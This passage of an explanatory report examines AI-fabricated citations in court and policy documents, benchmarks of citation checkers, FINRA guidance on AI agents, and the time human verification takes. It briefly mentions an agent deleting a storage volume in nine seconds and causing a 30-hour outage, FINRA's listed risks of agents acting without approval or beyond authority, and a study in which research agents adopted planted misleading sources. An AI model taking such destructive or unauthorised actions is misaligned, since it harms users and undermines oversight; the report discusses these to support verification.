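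Roberts would exempt people who represent themselves unless a judge decided otherwise. The exemption protects those least able to comply, but they account for 59% of the US cases in Charlotin's October count.

A link also does not prove that the source supports the claim. eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* (2026) points out that AI tools often attribute content to real cases that do not contain it. Misdescribed rulings and false quotations made up nearly half of the errors in the US court filings that Legal Reader described, and a lawyer could easily link those to real rulings. Roberts accepts this limit but argues that his rule would still remove the most common error.

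Page numbers may help more with misdescribed sources. Mondaq's *The Pinpoint Citation That Wasn't There* describes a New York rent dispute in which the defendant cited a 1934 US Supreme Court ruling for a point that did not appear on the cited page. The judge thought the errors were typical of AI, though the defendant denied using it. An advisory council has proposed requiring exact page references in New York's commercial courts, which would give readers one page to check instead of a whole ruling. Deloitte's invented quotation was similarly easy to disprove because the firm attributed it to two numbered paragraphs that did not exist.

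Walter would go further and make lawyers file a copy of every case they cite. Court software would reject any filing with a copy missing. He argues that a hallucinated case has no text to submit, but a model can write a fake ruling almost as easily as a fake citation. To catch fake rulings, the software would need to compare each copy with an official one, and if it could do that, it could look up the citation instead.

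### What automated citation checkers miss

Software can look up references much faster than people, but it makes many mistakes. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers built by others on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had already checked each reference by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had problems.

| Checker | Problem references it caught | Sound references it wrongly flagged |
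|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

HalRef flagged sound references about as often as bad ones, so it did no better than chance. Errors often came from badly extracted PDF text and gaps in the databases. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. Some of the 33 were real works with wrong details, so the percentages do not measure how well the tools find wholly invented references.

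Developers' claims about their tools can leave out the errors that matter. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) says its tool checks a paper in seconds on an ordinary laptop, but the tool missed nearly half the problems in Badalova and Mayr's test. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that another tool caught 94 of 100 known fakes, but its developers tested no genuine references, so a tool that flagged every reference would have scored 100.

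False alarms matter most when fakes are rare. If a share p of references is fake, and a checker catches a share d of the fakes and wrongly flags a share f of the genuine ones, then:

share of flags that are correct = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested a dozen language models on a large set of real and altered references, measuring the share of false references each model caught (d) and the share of real ones it wrongly flagged (f). Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the false references and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the real ones. If 2% of a list of 1,000 references were false, Sonnet would flag about 18 of the 20 false references and 158 real ones, so only about one flag in ten would be correct.

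The same error rates would be much less of a problem for a document like South Africa's draft policy, where at least 6 of the 67 references were fake. Sonnet would flag about 15 references, five or six of them fake. A reviewer picking references at random would have to check 26 for a 95% chance of finding even one fake. Sonnet's real results would probably be worse, because Kim and colleagues tested mostly computer science papers, and policy documents also cite laws, reports and web pages that scholarly databases may not cover.

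Letting a model search databases did not solve the problem. When Sonnet 4.6 could look up records, its false alarm rate rose from about 13% to 43%. Models in these tests tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing, although every database is missing some real references. A two-stage system built by Kim and colleagues caught 99% of false references and wrongly flagged only 3.7% of real ones. But they developed its first stage alongside the test, and they describe the result as an upper limit.

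A flag is a reason to check a reference, not proof that it is fake. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a second model searched the web for 75 references that an automated system had labelled as hallucinated, and judged 8 to be real. The tools in these tests also checked only whether a reference's details were right, so none would have detected that KPMG's articles did not describe AI agents.

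### Do search and source documents help?

Newer models invent far fewer references. In a 2023 study, 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated the same prompts with recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented citations, though some models still did. Made-up package names and errors in specialist subjects had become less common but had not disappeared.

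According to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, the researcher Maxim Topaz cautioned that invented references in published papers have still increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including old ones. Better models help an organisation only if its staff use them.

AI models can invent links even when they have access to the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with web search invented 4.8% of the web addresses they cited. For deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, the rate was 10.7%. The worst agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report. The researchers suspect that agents blend parts of addresses they have seen. Newer models may do better.

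A model can also find a real source and draw a false conclusion from it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) put misleading material among the sources that agents used. Models asked to check the material consistently recognised it as misleading, yet agents sometimes adopted its conclusions during a long research task. How authoritative the source looked affected whether they did. Safeguards applied before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

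Sugar describes a lawyer in Connecticut who used three AI tools to draft a filing in a case decided in August 2026. The filing contained four false quotations and misdescribed four rulings. The court fined the lawyer $3,500 and referred the matter to the state bar.

Search and better models therefore seem to reduce invented references but not eliminate them, and models still misread sources. It is less clear that these changes cause more misreadings. If inventions become rarer while misreadings stay equally common, misreadings will make up a larger share of the errors. Either way, reviewers will catch fewer errors by checking whether a source exists and more by reading it.

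### What FINRA asked of brokerages

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, published its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025. The report discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

The *GenAI* section of FINRA's report warns that misread rules and inaccurate client or market data can affect decisions. It suggests that firms test models for accuracy, log prompts and answers, record which model version they used and have people review the output. It also lists risks from AI agents, including acting without human approval, exceeding the user's authority and taking so many steps that nobody can trace the result. Firms could decide where a person must step in, track what agents do and restrict their actions.

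FINRA says brokerages "may want to consider" developing such procedures, although Fortune reported that FINRA had told them to do so. FINRA also states that its report creates no new legal or regulatory requirements. Rule 3110 already required brokerages to supervise their business, whatever technology they used. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* quotes FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, as saying that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI".

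Troutman's *Key Takeaways from FINRA's 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) calls FINRA's report a roadmap for examinations and enforcement, so a brokerage that ignored its suggestions could find it harder to argue that its supervision was reasonable. National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine* reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which also oversees investment advisers, plans to examine how firms monitor AI in areas that include trading.

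FINRA's most useful suggestion is probably keeping logs. Its member firms most commonly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information, the kind of task in which Lee and colleagues found that missing context changed decisions. A log would let a firm compare the summary with the filing after a bad trade, but it would not stop the trade unless someone made that comparison first.

FINRA has since looked more closely at agents. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* says the types of agents that firms are beginning to explore include ones that devise trading strategies and carry out transactions. That article creates no new requirements either.

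### What must the human open, and how long does it take?

In at least nine of the 13 cases compared earlier, people handled the false content before anyone published or used it, so the common advice to "keep a human in the loop" is not enough. Automation bias may be one reason they missed it. Another is that a person can be involved without opening anything beyond the model's answer. The Tenth Circuit's rule is better than the common advice because it specifies what the person must verify.

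Confirming that a source exists can be quick. The legal assistant in the HHS case searched for seven references in a day, and could have skipped most of that work if they had been real. Reporters at NOTUS went through 522 references in five days. The hardest cases take much longer. Xu and colleagues' 16 helpers spent a month checking.

Support checks take longer because someone has to find and read the relevant passage. No study cited here timed them in government or finance, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. At ten minutes per reference:

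| Document | References | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG's report | 45 | 7.5 hours |
| South Africa's draft policy | 67 | About 11 hours |
| The EU cybersecurity agency's report | 492 | 82 hours, or about two working weeks |

A news article may take less than ten minutes to check, and a law book may take far longer. Even so, KPMG could have checked its whole list in about a day. Deloitte would have struggled to check its Australian report in the one day its client's schedule allowed for corrections. A transport official who gets a draft rule from Gemini in 20 minutes may need days to check it, which is hard to fit into a 30-day target for the whole process.

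Checking a summary for omissions means reading the whole original. An investment firm could do this only for large positions and close decisions, where a missing caveat is most likely to matter. But it could still miss an omission that makes a bad investment look like an easy choice.

To check an agent's action, a person needs to open the system the agent is about to change. Checking which database a storage volume belongs to might take a minute, which is much longer than the nine seconds the PocketOS agent needed to delete one but far shorter than a 30-hour outage. Requiring approval for every harmless command would waste that minute many times a day, so it makes sense to require it only for deletions, payments and other steps that are hard to undo.

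An official checking a document could confirm that every source exists, then read the sources behind the claims that determine spending or impose a condition. HHS's Tier 1 notice had three such claims about body literacy, and the Newfoundland and Labrador plan had two doubtful ones about the cost of hiring nurses and doctors.

Reviewers should also be able to reject a claim without having to correct it. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, people questioned fewer figures when they had to correct the ones they questioned. An official who finds that a cited study does not exist should be free to delete the sentence and leave the writer to find real evidence.
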